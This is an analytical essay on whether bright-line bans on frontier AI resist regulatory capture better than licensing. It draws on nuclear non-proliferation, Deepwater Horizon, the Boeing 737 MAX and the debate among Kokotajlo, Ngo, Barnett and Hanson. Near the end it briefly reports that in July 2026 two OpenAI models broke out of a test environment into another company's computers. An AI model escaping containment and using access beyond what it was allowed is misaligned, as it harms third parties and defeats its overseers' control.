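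Inspections have worked best at sites that governments declare. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared facilities, and inspectors discovered its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but it binds only the countries that accept it.

The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan found another way around the controls. In the 1970s he took designs for uranium centrifuges from his workplace in the Netherlands, and Pakistan used them in its bomb programme. From the late 1980s his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using middlemen in Dubai and Europe and parts made in Malaysia. According to a letter Khan later released, North Korea had paid more than $3 million to Pakistani military officers. The officers denied it, and the letter may not be genuine.

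The network lasted until 2003, when American, British and other authorities stopped a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya. Libya gave up its programme within months without having built a weapon. Khan confessed on television, and Pakistan's president pardoned him. A corrupt or complicit state had let its leading weapons scientist sell the technology for some 15 years. But customers still had to build and run large, delicate plants, which gave intelligence agencies time to find them.

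The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a selective ban, since it lets five countries keep their weapons. It seems to have slowed the spread of the bomb to other countries but done little to restrain the leading nuclear powers. By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 warheads between them. A selective AI treaty could likewise keep most countries from building advanced AI without slowing the frontier developers, whose systems campaigners fear most.

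### How common is restraint?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people often slow down valuable technologies out of caution or ethical concern. Her examples include genetically modified food, nuclear energy, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection was killing 500,000 people a year. Countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, although no explicit agreement binds them all, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Grace says she is guessing at the economic value of these technologies.

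The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects more cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a proposed bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. He reports that governments started or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Evidently, the belief that a law exists can deter people even without enforcement.

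Both lists were easier to compile with hindsight. A critic could make an equally long list of harmful technologies that nobody stopped in time, such as cigarettes. Measuring how common restraint is would require a list of all tempting but dangerous technologies, drawn up without knowing what became of them. Maas replies that the bias runs the other way, because people remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they didn't. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how often restraint succeeds. The five cases in this section aren't a random sample either.

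For nuclear weapons, unlike the other technologies, Maas gives a rough total of 31 to 38 programmes. If each belonged to a different country, between 71% and 76% of them have not led to a present-day arsenal. This is an impressive record for limiting the number of countries with the bomb, but it is less encouraging about superintelligence, since nine countries still have nuclear weapons.

Many of Maas's examples also have little to do with laws. Governments dropped projects because of cost, infighting or a change of leader. Maas attributes the end of France's hovertrain to conflicts of interest among the state elite, so corruption may itself have stopped that technology. But this doesn't show that a corrupt government can stop a technology on purpose.

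Another objection is that few of these technologies offered as much profit or power as AI. Leaded petrol had earnings in the billions by the 1950s, according to Kovarik, and its makers held off federal limits for half a century. Grace answers that an AI that would destroy its makers is worth nothing to them, so nobody who understood the danger would have a reason to build it. She acknowledges that an AI's makers may misjudge the danger or care more about a chance of success. The leading developers disagree about the risk, and a company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% may still want to go first.

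Grace has a better point against the premise that bad rules don't slow the danger. She suspects that people in this debate treat regulation as worthless unless it will stop every dangerous project, when real obstacles usually have some limited effect. Prohibition and the export controls on chips are both examples of such obstacles.

### Where AI fits

Maas himself doubts that AI has the features that made restraint easier in the past. Governments found it easier to abandon technologies that took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing until they were finished. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. Several AI companies compete, and they can sell each model on the way to superintelligence. But public aversion to AI has grown since he wrote in 2022, as the data centre votes suggest.

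The table compares AI with the five cases on five features that seem to have made a difference.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Alcohol | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Known from the start | Available within years | Few that drinkers wanted | Other weapons | Other weapons, or a protector | Weaker or specialised AI |
| Suppliers | Very few | Some dozens of producers | Anyone with a still | Any state with good laboratories | Few, for the hardest parts | Very few, for chips |
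| Ease of detection | High: test the fuel | High: test the air | Low for small producers | Very low | Fairly high for large plants | High for large sites, low for small sites and new algorithms |
| Military value | Some, in aircraft fuel | Little | None | Doubtful | Very high | High |
| Public visibility | Low from the late 1920s to the 1960s | High after 1985 | Very high | Low | High | High for AI, low for technical rules |

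Superintelligence is harder to find a substitute for than CFCs were, but easier than alcohol. A hospital or a software company could manage with weaker AI, much as a refrigerator works with a different gas. But an investor who hopes to own the first superintelligence will not accept a weaker model in its place. AI companies also have no replacement to sell that promises as much, whereas DuPont could sell the replacement for its CFCs.

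The feature of AI that most helps regulators is the small number of suppliers in the chip supply chain, which creates chokepoints that alcohol never had. But the Innospec case shows that a sole supplier can also pay the bribes. A government that has authority over such a company has to restrict what the company makes and exports, which Britain did not do with Innospec.

While training AI takes tens of thousands of chips, detecting a secret site is most like detecting a nuclear weapons program. As algorithms improve, the site can be smaller, and detection becomes more like finding biological weapons. A treaty that worked at first could then stop working even if no one took a bribe.

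A technology's military value makes it harder to ban. Governments gave up leaded petrol and CFCs without fearing that a rival would use them to win a war. When armed forces wanted the technology, as with nuclear weapons, the strongest states exempted themselves or cheated. AI is useful to armies, which is a reason to expect selective rules even from governments that no company has captured.

AI is more visible to the public than leaded petrol was, which is an advantage. By the 1970s, the public had forgotten leaded petrol's early critics. The ozone hole gave people a clear picture of the danger a year before DuPont changed its position. AI incidents have also drawn attention, but people pay as little attention to the wording of a compute threshold as they did to Ethyl's contract with the Bureau of Mines.

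The greatest difficulty is that bans take a long time. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol, and about fifty between the first warnings about leaded petrol and the EPA's rule. For AI, one could start counting in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up the most dangerous technologies, or in the last few years, when lawmakers began to take the idea seriously. Ending the sale of leaded petrol still saved lives after 98 years, because the harm built up slowly and a late law could still prevent some of it. If superintelligence is as dangerous as campaigners believe, a ban passed after somebody has built it may be useless.

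## Whether a simple ban is harder to corrupt than licensing

For decades, American officials could not judge the safety of leaded petrol for themselves, because its maker ran the research. Some campaigners conclude that an AI law should leave officials as little as possible to judge. They prefer a bright-line rule, such as a ban on training any model with more than a fixed number of calculations, to a licensing agency that decides which models are safe enough.

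### The case for giving officials less to decide

Their argument has five steps:

1. A licensing agency has to answer technical questions that most officials cannot answer alone, such as whether a model would deceive its developers.
2. The companies it regulates employ most of the people who can answer them.
3. The agency will therefore rely on the companies' staff, tests and data, and companies can use that reliance to bend its decisions.
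4. A ban raises few such questions, because officials only have to establish whether somebody did the forbidden thing.
5. So a ban is harder to corrupt.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in April 2024, in the comments on Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), that a pause would be harder "to get regulatory-captured than something more nuanced". He feared that the policies then in favour, which relied on testing models and fixing the problems found, would turn into a selective ban that spared the biggest developers. But he didn't expect a pause, because he thought the companies were too powerful, and he considered some of the more complicated proposals better and more achievable. Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, which he founded, relies on licensing and leaves many decisions to officials.

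Grace adds that it takes much less understanding to slow something down than to make it work well. Badly informed regulations slow whole industries every day, usually by accident, so she tentatively expects even badly aimed limits to slow AI. This is a good answer to the worry that regulators are ignorant, but a weaker answer to the worry that companies have captured them, because a captured regulator makes mistakes where a company wants them rather than at random. A clumsy law also restricts people nobody is worried about, who may then join the campaign to repeal it.

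The blogger Scott Alexander reports a related argument in *Pause For Thought* (2023). Supporters of an AI regulator told sceptics that regulation "fails in a predictable direction", because it usually prevents bad things but also prevents good ones. American drug regulators keep most unsafe medicines off the market, but their delays kill people waiting for good ones. San Francisco's housing regulators approve few buildings of any kind, so they approve few bad ones. An AI agency that worked the same way would be far too cautious, and people who fear extinction want that caution.

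Licensing agencies can be too lenient as well as too strict. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the painkiller OxyContin with a label suggesting that its slow release made abuse less likely, and the official who oversaw the review later worked for the manufacturer. The agencies that oversaw oil rigs and airliners also permitted too much.

### Oil rigs

Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS) regulated offshore drilling in the United States. It also leased out the seabed and collected the revenue, so safety rules that slowed drilling cost the government money. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped.

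The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, appointed by President Obama, found that the MMS had tried under several administrations to make companies adopt a documented system for managing safety. Industry opposition delayed this rule until September 2010, five months after the explosion. Industry objections also blocked a plan to collect more data on accidents, so companies had no legal duty to report near misses. Among comparable countries, American operators reported the highest death rate but the lowest injury rate, which suggests that many injuries went unreported. On some matters the MMS had no rule. For example, the rig's crew failed to recognize from a pressure test that the well was leaking, and the MMS had never required that test.

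The agency also lacked the knowledge to write better rules. Bob Graham, who co-chaired the commission, said regulators were "consistently outmatched", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The American Petroleum Institute had the knowledge, but it both ran the industry's technical committees and lobbied for more drilling, as the campaign group Oil Change International noted in *API is compromised says Deepwater report*. This is consistent with the second and third steps of the argument.

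Inspectors were also close to the people they inspected. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010) describes an MMS office in Louisiana where staff routinely accepted gifts from oil companies, including meals and invitations to shooting contests. One inspector wrote in an email that he took gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". This office did not oversee the Macondo well. The gifts mostly stopped after January 2007, when the MMS dismissed Donald Howard, a supervisor in New Orleans.

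Howard had accepted trips and other gifts worth about $6,700 from a drilling contractor, Rowan. He then improperly issued a letter ordering Rowan to salvage a sunken rig, apparently at the company's own request. The letter seemed important to Rowan's attempt to collect $90 million in insurance. Howard pleaded guilty to making a false statement by not declaring the gifts, and received a year's probation and a $3,000 fine. Nobody proved that he wrote the letter in return for the gifts. But the power to issue such letters is the sort of discretion that defenders of bright-line rules want to abolish, since a letter that an official can easily write could be worth millions to a company.

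Other evidence against the MMS is weaker than it sounds. One inspector carried out four inspections of a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it, and recorded no violations. In 47 earlier inspections of the same company's platforms, he had recorded 16. If those 16 came from 16 separate inspections, the chance of finding nothing in four honest visits would be

(31 ÷ 47)⁴ ≈ 19%,

and it would be higher if some visits had turned up several violations. A short 2026 essay about AI and other industries, *Regulatory Capture*, says that safety records had been falsified. The Inspector General's investigators checked 556 files from the Louisiana office for this and could not confirm it. Missing rules probably did more harm than crooked inspectors, and companies had kept those rules off the books through ordinary lobbying.

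### Airliners

Regulators can depend on an industry without taking gifts. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American airliner but has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who answered said they had experienced undue pressure.

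Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing roughly quadrupled how far the software could move part of the tail, but several FAA staff who needed to know about the change did not. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. In October 2018 and March 2019, bad sensor readings set off the software on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA had estimated that without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

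Yet delegation coincided with an excellent safety record. From February 2009 until January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. One reason is probably that airlines and manufacturers lose customers when planes crash, so they usually want the checks to work. Aviation also became safe by learning from thousands of accidents, which would be too dangerous with superintelligence.

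### Two blunt bans that worked

Both agencies' failures led to simple bans, and companies obeyed them. In May 2010 the Interior Department, which ran the MMS, suspended deepwater drilling for six months. This stopped even rigs that had nothing to do with BP. According to the House Oversight Committee's *BP Oil Spill Recovery Effort* (2012), a staff report critical of the White House, the other option was a narrower ban on the riskiest practices. In March 2019 the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, later than most other countries' regulators, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Officials could check compliance without understanding MCAS, because they only needed to see whether the planes were flying.

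These bans are good evidence for the fourth step, that a ban needs little expertise to enforce. But they needed a disaster first, and they were easier to obey than a ban on superintelligence would be, because the companies expected to resume work soon.

Even so, the drilling ban had a cutoff that companies could challenge. It applied to wells in more than 500 feet of water, and a federal judge blocked it within a month because he thought officials hadn't justified such a broad ban. The department then issued a new version based on rigs' equipment instead of water depth, which it lifted in October.

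### Nuclear power, where critics make both complaints

The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics accused it of putting promotion first. Congress therefore gave regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which began work in 1975.

Critics have accused the NRC of serving the industry too. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year for a safety inspection. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole in the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely to limit the owner's costs.

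Other critics say that the NRC has strangled the industry. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work on its first application for design approval. The United States built very few new reactors under the NRC, and Alexander gives the agency as an example of failing in the cautious direction. But he oversimplifies when he writes that the country has had no major nuclear accident since 1975 because the agency prevented any plants from being built until 2023. Dozens of reactors already planned or under construction opened after 1975, and high interest rates and slow growth in demand for electricity were part of the reason many others were cancelled. A reactor at Three Mile Island also partly melted down in 1979, although little radiation escaped.

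An agency seems to make the mistakes that draw the fewest complaints. When the MMS delayed drilling, oil companies and politicians complained, but few people noticed when a rule was missing. New reactors faced organised local opponents and a nervous public, while shutting down a running reactor cost its owner money every day. That would explain why the NRC could be strict with new projects and lenient with old ones.

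An AI licensing agency might do the same. A new company with an unfamiliar system would have few defenders, while millions of people would complain if the agency withdrew a model they used every day. That would produce the selective ban Kokotajlo feared, even if nobody lobbied for it.

### What a ban leaves to argue about

A ban has to define what it forbids, and companies can lobby over the definition. *What could a policy banning AGI look like* (2024) reports that its pseudonymous writer, TsviBT, asked between five and ten people what a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could look like, and none had thought about it. Drafters have since proposed definitions, including the compute thresholds in the MIRI treaty and the broad wording of the Sanders–Casar bill.

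Hernandez (2025), a lawyer, argues in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* that a ban on AI that could cause human extinction would be useless in court, because nobody could prove a breach until it was too late. She points to the precise numbers in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. If politicians have to choose the line for AI, she expects them to choose a compute threshold because it is easy to measure, and she expects company lawyers to find ways around it. She would rather ban dangerous capabilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself without human help. Such a ban would match the danger more closely than a compute threshold, but it would require testing, and most of the people who know how to do that work for the AI companies.

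Her missile example also shows that a government can get around a precise limit. The numbers come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary arrangement in which exporting countries agree to refuse nearly all sales of anything more capable. Large military drones exceeded the limits. In 2020 the Trump administration left both numbers unchanged but decided to treat drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as though they were below them, which helped American manufacturers sell more of these drones.

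Companies can also redesign a product so that a ban no longer covers it. The 1994 American ban on assault weapons covered certain named guns, as well as any semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine and at least two listed features, such as a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor. Manufacturers removed some of these features and kept selling otherwise similar rifles. Guns made before the ban stayed legal, and Congress let the law expire after ten years. Alexander quotes a similar prediction about AI from Nora Belrose, who opposes a pause. She expects developers to build models with fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than the law covers, and to use them more efficiently.

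Exemptions give companies another way to avoid a ban. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to AI developed solely for scientific research. Under a ban on superintelligence, a frontier developer with an army contract could ask for a similar exemption. If an official has to decide whether each project is military, the ban has become a licensing system for anyone who can claim to work for the army. Prohibition's exemption for medicinal whiskey worked similarly, and bootleggers like George Remus bought their way into it.

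### Who would fight to keep the law

Companies would probably fight a ban harder than a licensing system. A licence lets a developer sell its model and may keep out competitors, so licensed developers have some reason to defend the system. Nobody in the industry earns money from a ban on frontier training, so rival AI camps would probably unite against it.

Suppose five developers would each earn $20 billion a year from models that a ban forbids. If spending $1 billion on a campaign raised the chance of repeal by two percentage points, and repeal brought one extra year of earnings, the campaign would be worth

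0.02 × 5 × $20 billion = $2 billion

to the five together. They would double their money with a campaign more than twelve times as large as everything AI super PACs spent on the 2026 elections. (These earnings and odds are invented.) A single developer would gain only $400 million and would not pay for the campaign alone, but five companies can easily share a bill.

Some of the people whose views Alexander reports think regulation would last longer than a total stop for this reason. Many industries stay heavily regulated permanently, with little objection except from a few libertarians. Matthew Barnett, who opposes most kinds of pause, worries instead that a temporary ban would become permanent. He points out that this has happened before, including with the ban on above-ground nuclear tests, though no industry was losing billions in sales because of that ban.

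### When judgement helps

Bright-line rules also stop honest officials from using what they know. That knowledge helps to explain why extra random inspections did so little in the second Gujarat experiment. When the state's pollution regulator chose which factories to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate from a model of the regulator's behaviour that the inspections it chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have, even though it had poor information about the factories.

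This is a good argument for letting inspectors decide where to look, but not for letting them decide what is legal. Gujarat's pollution limits were fixed numbers, and an AI law can likewise set a fixed compute threshold while letting inspectors choose which data centres to visit. Inspectors could still take bribes to never visit a site, so it would be worth paying for a few random visits as a check on them. A fixed limit makes a lie easier to prove, because a second inspector can repeat the measurement, but it doesn't stop people from lying. In the earlier experiment, Gujarat's auditors falsely reported readings just below the limit.

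The National Commission went further and recommended giving regulators more to judge. It wanted stricter fixed rules for drilling, but also a "safety case" for each risky operation, as in the North Sea. The company would have to identify the dangers of a particular well and explain how it would manage them. No list of rules covers every well, and surely none covers every AI model. But the commission also wanted a new, independent agency with much more expertise, because an agency as weak as the MMS could not have judged a safety case.

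### One lobbyist and two laws

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and sends the same lobbyist to two countries. One country bans training above 10²⁶ calculations. The other has a "safe until shown dangerous" licence, which an agency must grant within 90 days unless it can show that the model is dangerous.

In the first country, she could ask the legislature to raise the threshold to 10²⁷, but opponents could explain to voters in one sentence what she was doing. She could more quietly ask officials how they count calculations. Suppose 0.9 × 10²⁶ calculations go into the model's initial training on text and the other 2.1 × 10²⁶ into later training by trial and error. If officials rule that only the initial training counts, the model becomes legal. The legislature can prevent this by writing the counting method into the law.

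She could also just wait. If the calculations needed for a given ability fall 3.22-fold a year, an equally capable model will fit under the threshold in

ln(3) ÷ ln(3.22) ≈ 0.94 years,

or about eleven months. All she has to do in the meantime is stop the legislature from lowering the threshold.

A company's lobbyist has more ways to weaken a licensing law than a simple ban. Suppose the law lets the company release a model unless an agency finds it dangerous within 90 days. The lobbyist can offer the agency the company's own safety tests, hire away the agency's best evaluator, or persuade a budget committee to cut its staff so that it can't finish the assessment in time. She can also argue that "dangerous" means the model has already hurt somebody. None of this needs a vote that the public would notice, and most of it would work again for the next model. If the law instead required the company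 to prove that the model is safe, delay would keep the model off the market, but the agency would still depend on the company's evidence.

To compare the two laws, again with invented numbers, suppose the industry produces one dangerous model a year for five years. In the licensing country, the lobbyist has a 20% chance of getting each one approved, independently of the others. In the country with the ban, she has a 10% chance each year of breaking the threshold, which would make that year's model and all later ones legal.

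| | Chance that at least one dangerous model gets through | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% | 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 |
| Threshold | 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41% | 1.3 |

The threshold is less likely to fail than the licence, but it lets more models through on average because corrupting it once removes the limit for everybody. If a single model could end humanity, the threshold is better because what matters is the chance of any failure (the first column). If each model does limited harm, such as helping criminals hack companies, the licence is slightly better.

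If the lobbyist's chance of breaking the threshold rises to 20% a year, the threshold loses its advantage in the first column. The chance could easily rise that high if each yearly cut needed a new vote.

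## Whether a corrupted restriction would be worse than none

The fourth premise of the argument from corruption is that AI laws could leave people in more danger than no law at all. This is worse than a law simply failing, as when a company gets a compute threshold raised so far that the public is back where it was before the law. Critics have described several ways a law could increase the danger, and some are much more relevant to catastrophe than others.

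### Rules that protect the leading companies

Thomas Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, warns that AI safety has "enormous potential" for regulatory capture. Dickinson, who cites him, gives three reasons: AI changes fast, the companies know far more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. He fears that lawmakers in a hurry will respond to public anxiety with laws that protect the companies people are anxious about.

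Pressure could also come from outside the industry. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, whose lobbies are among the strongest in America. A single AI regulator would give them one place to ask for favours, such as a rule that a licensed professional must check an AI system's work. Ball is less worried about the technology companies, which he says have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades.

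These harms are real, but most are not catastrophic. People would pay more for worse products, and some good companies would never start. A law that left three frontier developers instead of ten might reduce the danger, since inspectors would have fewer sites to watch and the developers would have fewer rivals to race. Critics who claim that a captured law is more dangerous than none need to show that it would make AI itself less safe.

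*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes one way this could happen. In its model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system, another company adapts it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. Each decides how much to spend on safety. In a simple case, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, each unit of safety in the finished product brings in 4 in revenue, which the companies split equally, and adding x units of safety costs a company x².

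- **No rule.** Each company adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety of 2. Each earns 2 × 2 − 1² = 3.
- **A weak rule for the adapter only.** The finished product must reach 1.6. The developer can now add nothing, because the law forces the adapter to make up the difference. The developer earns 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, which is more than before, and the adapter is left with 3.2 − 1.6² = 0.64. Safety has fallen from 2 to 1.6.
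- **A rule for both.** The developer must add 1.2 and the finished product must reach 2.4. Each company earns 2 × 2.4 − 1.2² = 3.36, and the product is safer than it was without a law.

A developer with influence over the legislature therefore has a motive to put the legal duties on its customers. But the harm comes from where the duties fall, and in the same model, well-placed rules can benefit everyone. The state laws in California and New York avoid this mistake because they apply to frontier developers.

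The result also depends on the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a similar model and finds that rules for the adapting companies do not reduce anyone's spending on safety, though very strict ones can make those companies give up on using AI. Moderate rules for the developer always help if the adapting companies spend something on safety, because the developer would otherwise spend too little. However, the model assumes well-designed audits and large enough fines, and people who expect corruption doubt that assumption.

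### Governments that want AI for themselves

The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok thinks governments are the wrong institution to trust with this problem even without bribery. Most of the harm from human extinction would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so he expects politicians to ignore it, though they do care about military rivals. He notes that governments regulated nuclear technology strictly but still raced to build the bomb while civilian nuclear power stagnated. He expects AI laws will likewise restrict useful products while armies keep developing military AI.

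He also doubts that campaigners can control the results of their campaigns. In 1970, American environmentalists won the National Environmental Policy Act, a powerful law that makes federal agencies study a project's effects before approving it. According to Tabarrok, the act now obstructs clean energy because oil and gas projects have exemptions that solar and wind farms lack. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs.

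One reader, cousin_it, asked why anyone should trust companies instead, since they care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies look further ahead than politicians because their value today depends on future earnings. A farmer about to retire won't ruin his soil, since a buyer would then pay less for the farm. But he has much less reason to keep his pesticides out of a neighbour's well. Similarly, an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who own no part of the company that caused it. Tabarrok accepts that companies have badly flawed incentives and asks whether governments can reliably improve them.

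The military race is also a weaker argument against a law than it looks, because governments can build dangerous AI with or without the law. The race counts against the law only to the extent that the law speeds it up, for instance by pushing researchers and chips out of companies and into secret military projects. Stopping a government from building such systems would itself require a law.

Money can also influence a decision to leave AI unregulated. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mainly feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends being equally suspicious of companies that lobby for regulation and companies that lobby against it. An official who cites the danger of capture as a reason not to regulate may be sincere, but may also be saying what an industry donor wants to hear.

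### A ban that exempts the strongest

Under a selective ban, weaker developers have to stop while a favoured company or the state carries on. Rudi C, a commenter on Tabarrok's essay, thought the policies under discussion in 2024 would lead to such a ban, and that closed development by a few powerful institutions would almost surely end in a totalitarian regime, which he considered worse than extinction. Kokotajlo shared the fear about favoured companies and said it was part of why he had left OpenAI, but he replied that most people who want a pause want it to bind the biggest developers above all.

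A ban that exempts the leading developer can be worse than no ban because it prolongs that developer's lead. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its rivals. Without a ban, it has the most capable AI to itself for about six months. If a ban stops only the rivals, the monopoly lasts as long as the ban. A government that kept such a system for itself could use it to watch its citizens, rig elections or replace soldiers, and no competitor could offer the opposition anything comparable.

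Unrestricted development could also concentrate power, if one company or government got far enough ahead. Another commenter, Wei Dai, whose parents lived under totalitarianism, thinks human-level AI makes totalitarianism more likely. He supports a pause partly to gain time to deal with that risk. Rudi C countered that AI might also help individuals resist a state. Nobody has good evidence about which effect would be larger.

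Kokotajlo thinks some kinds of regulation would make totalitarianism less likely. At a minimum, he wanted developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project. His most ambitious proposal was a single United Nations project in which many countries could see the work and vote on each large training run. A corrupt government would find it hard to use the reporting duty against its citizens, but the single project would be far more dangerous if somebody captured it.

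### A pause that never ends

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) fears that a pause on AI could last too long. He put the chance at between 10% and 50% that society will delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Legislators could ban advanced AI outright or keep extending a temporary pause, and regulators could make the requirements so strict that nobody meets them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear industry for three months, and the suspension became part of a complete phase-out. A pause on AI might be even harder to end if developers first had to prove their systems safe, which Barnett doubts anybody could do within decades.

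His greater worry is how governments would enforce it. As training gets cheaper, more people can break the law, and any country that cheats could become enormously rich. He notes that governments cannot even agree to abolish tax havens, and cheating on AI would pay far better. He concludes, though he is uncertain, that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. Such a state might also create habits of distrust and corruption that outlast the pause.

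Robin Hanson (2026), in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, reaches a similar conclusion from newer figures. Hanson, an economist, objects to the word "pause", because he sees little reason to expect a breakthrough in controlling AI that would let governments lift the rules. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a range from threefold to thirtyfold. At those rates, something that costs $1 billion today would cost this much in three years:

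| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after three years |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | $37 million |
| 10-fold | $1 million |
| 30-fold | $37,000 |

Hanson's figures are for using AI, not training it, so they probably overstate how fast a limit on training would have to spread. Still, a regulator that starts with a few companies would soon have to supervise thousands, and because no sharp line separates AI from other software, Hanson thinks it could end up supervising most computing. That would create more opportunities for corruption, because an agency with power over most computers has many more favours to sell.

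Neither Hanson nor Barnett shows that a shorter pause needs a world government. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without one, and a secret AI developer, unlike a tax haven, needs chips from a handful of factories. The danger grows with the length of the pause. A ten-year pause like the one in Plan A could rely mostly on watching chips and data centres. MIRI's draft treaty, which would restrict research for decades if necessary, is much closer to what Barnett fears.

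A pause can also do harm when it ends. Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* warns that chips would keep improving while training stood still. If their performance for the price doubles every 2.5 years, it would grow 16-fold over a ten-year pause, and developers would get all of that improvement at once if the pause ended suddenly. Frontier developers now gain about that much effective compute in a single year, so the jump would be alarming but not unheard of. Ten years of better algorithms could make it far larger. Belrose also expects a pause in only some countries to drive reckless researchers abroad or underground. One critic replied that campaigners intend a national pause as a temporary step toward stronger international rules, but Belrose could not see the difference.

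Belrose and Hanson also worry that a pause would hold back safety research, although Barnett counts the extra time for such research as a benefit. Hanson points out that people usually learn to control things by observing and handling them. A reader of his essay replied that haste is also dangerous, and guessed that nearly half the risk in an unregulated race comes from foolish mistakes companies could avoid with methods they already know.

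Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he wrote in 2023 that the arguments for catastrophe were too abstract and had little support from how real systems behaved. There is more evidence now. In July 2026, two of OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's computers. That is still very far from a takeover, but it makes loss of control harder to call purely hypothetical.

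Waiting for strong evidence can also be a mistake. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that setting the standard of evidence too high leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, citing the tobacco debate as a precedent. Leaded petrol is another, since its maker controlled the research for decades.

### Ngo and Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo first responded to Tabarrok that campaigners already know governments are flawed. He wrote that they accept that regulation often goes wrong but believe the world is in even more danger without it.

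Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, doubted that they had thought much about capture, since he had seen little writing on how it could increase the risk of catastrophe. He also distrusted the reasoning. He quoted the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who advises people who think everything is doomed to "try not to mess anything up". If they are right, humanity probably loses whatever they do, so they should plan for being wrong, in which case their own drastic action could cause the damage.

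Ngo added that people who put the risk at 10% used to be natural allies of those who put it above 80%. He thought the laws that would satisfy the more worried group had a significant chance of causing a catastrophe, either by leading to totalitarianism or because governments turned out to be worse than companies at making AI safe.

Kokotajlo was surprised, because he remembered telling Ngo several times that capture was a danger and perhaps the most likely outcome. He compared regulation to an operation that often fails but that surgeons still perform because the patient will probably die without it. He said he wanted specific rules, not more regulation in general, and asked Ngo which serious proposals could lead to totalitarianism.

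### When a risky law is worth having

Kokotajlo's surgery comparison can be put as a formula. Let

- r be the risk of catastrophe without the law,
- e the share of that risk which a working law removes,
- c the chance that somebody captures the law,
- h the risk of catastrophe that a captured law adds.

With probability 1 − c the law works and lowers the risk by e × r. With probability c it is captured and raises the risk by h. The law is worth having when

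(1 − c) × e × r > c × h.

Suppose a working law would remove 30% of the risk, and the chance of capture is 60%. For someone who puts the risk at 10%, the left side is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.2%. Dividing by 0.6 gives the largest acceptable h, which is 2%. At a risk of 50%, the limit is 10%. The table shows how the limit changes with the chance of capture.

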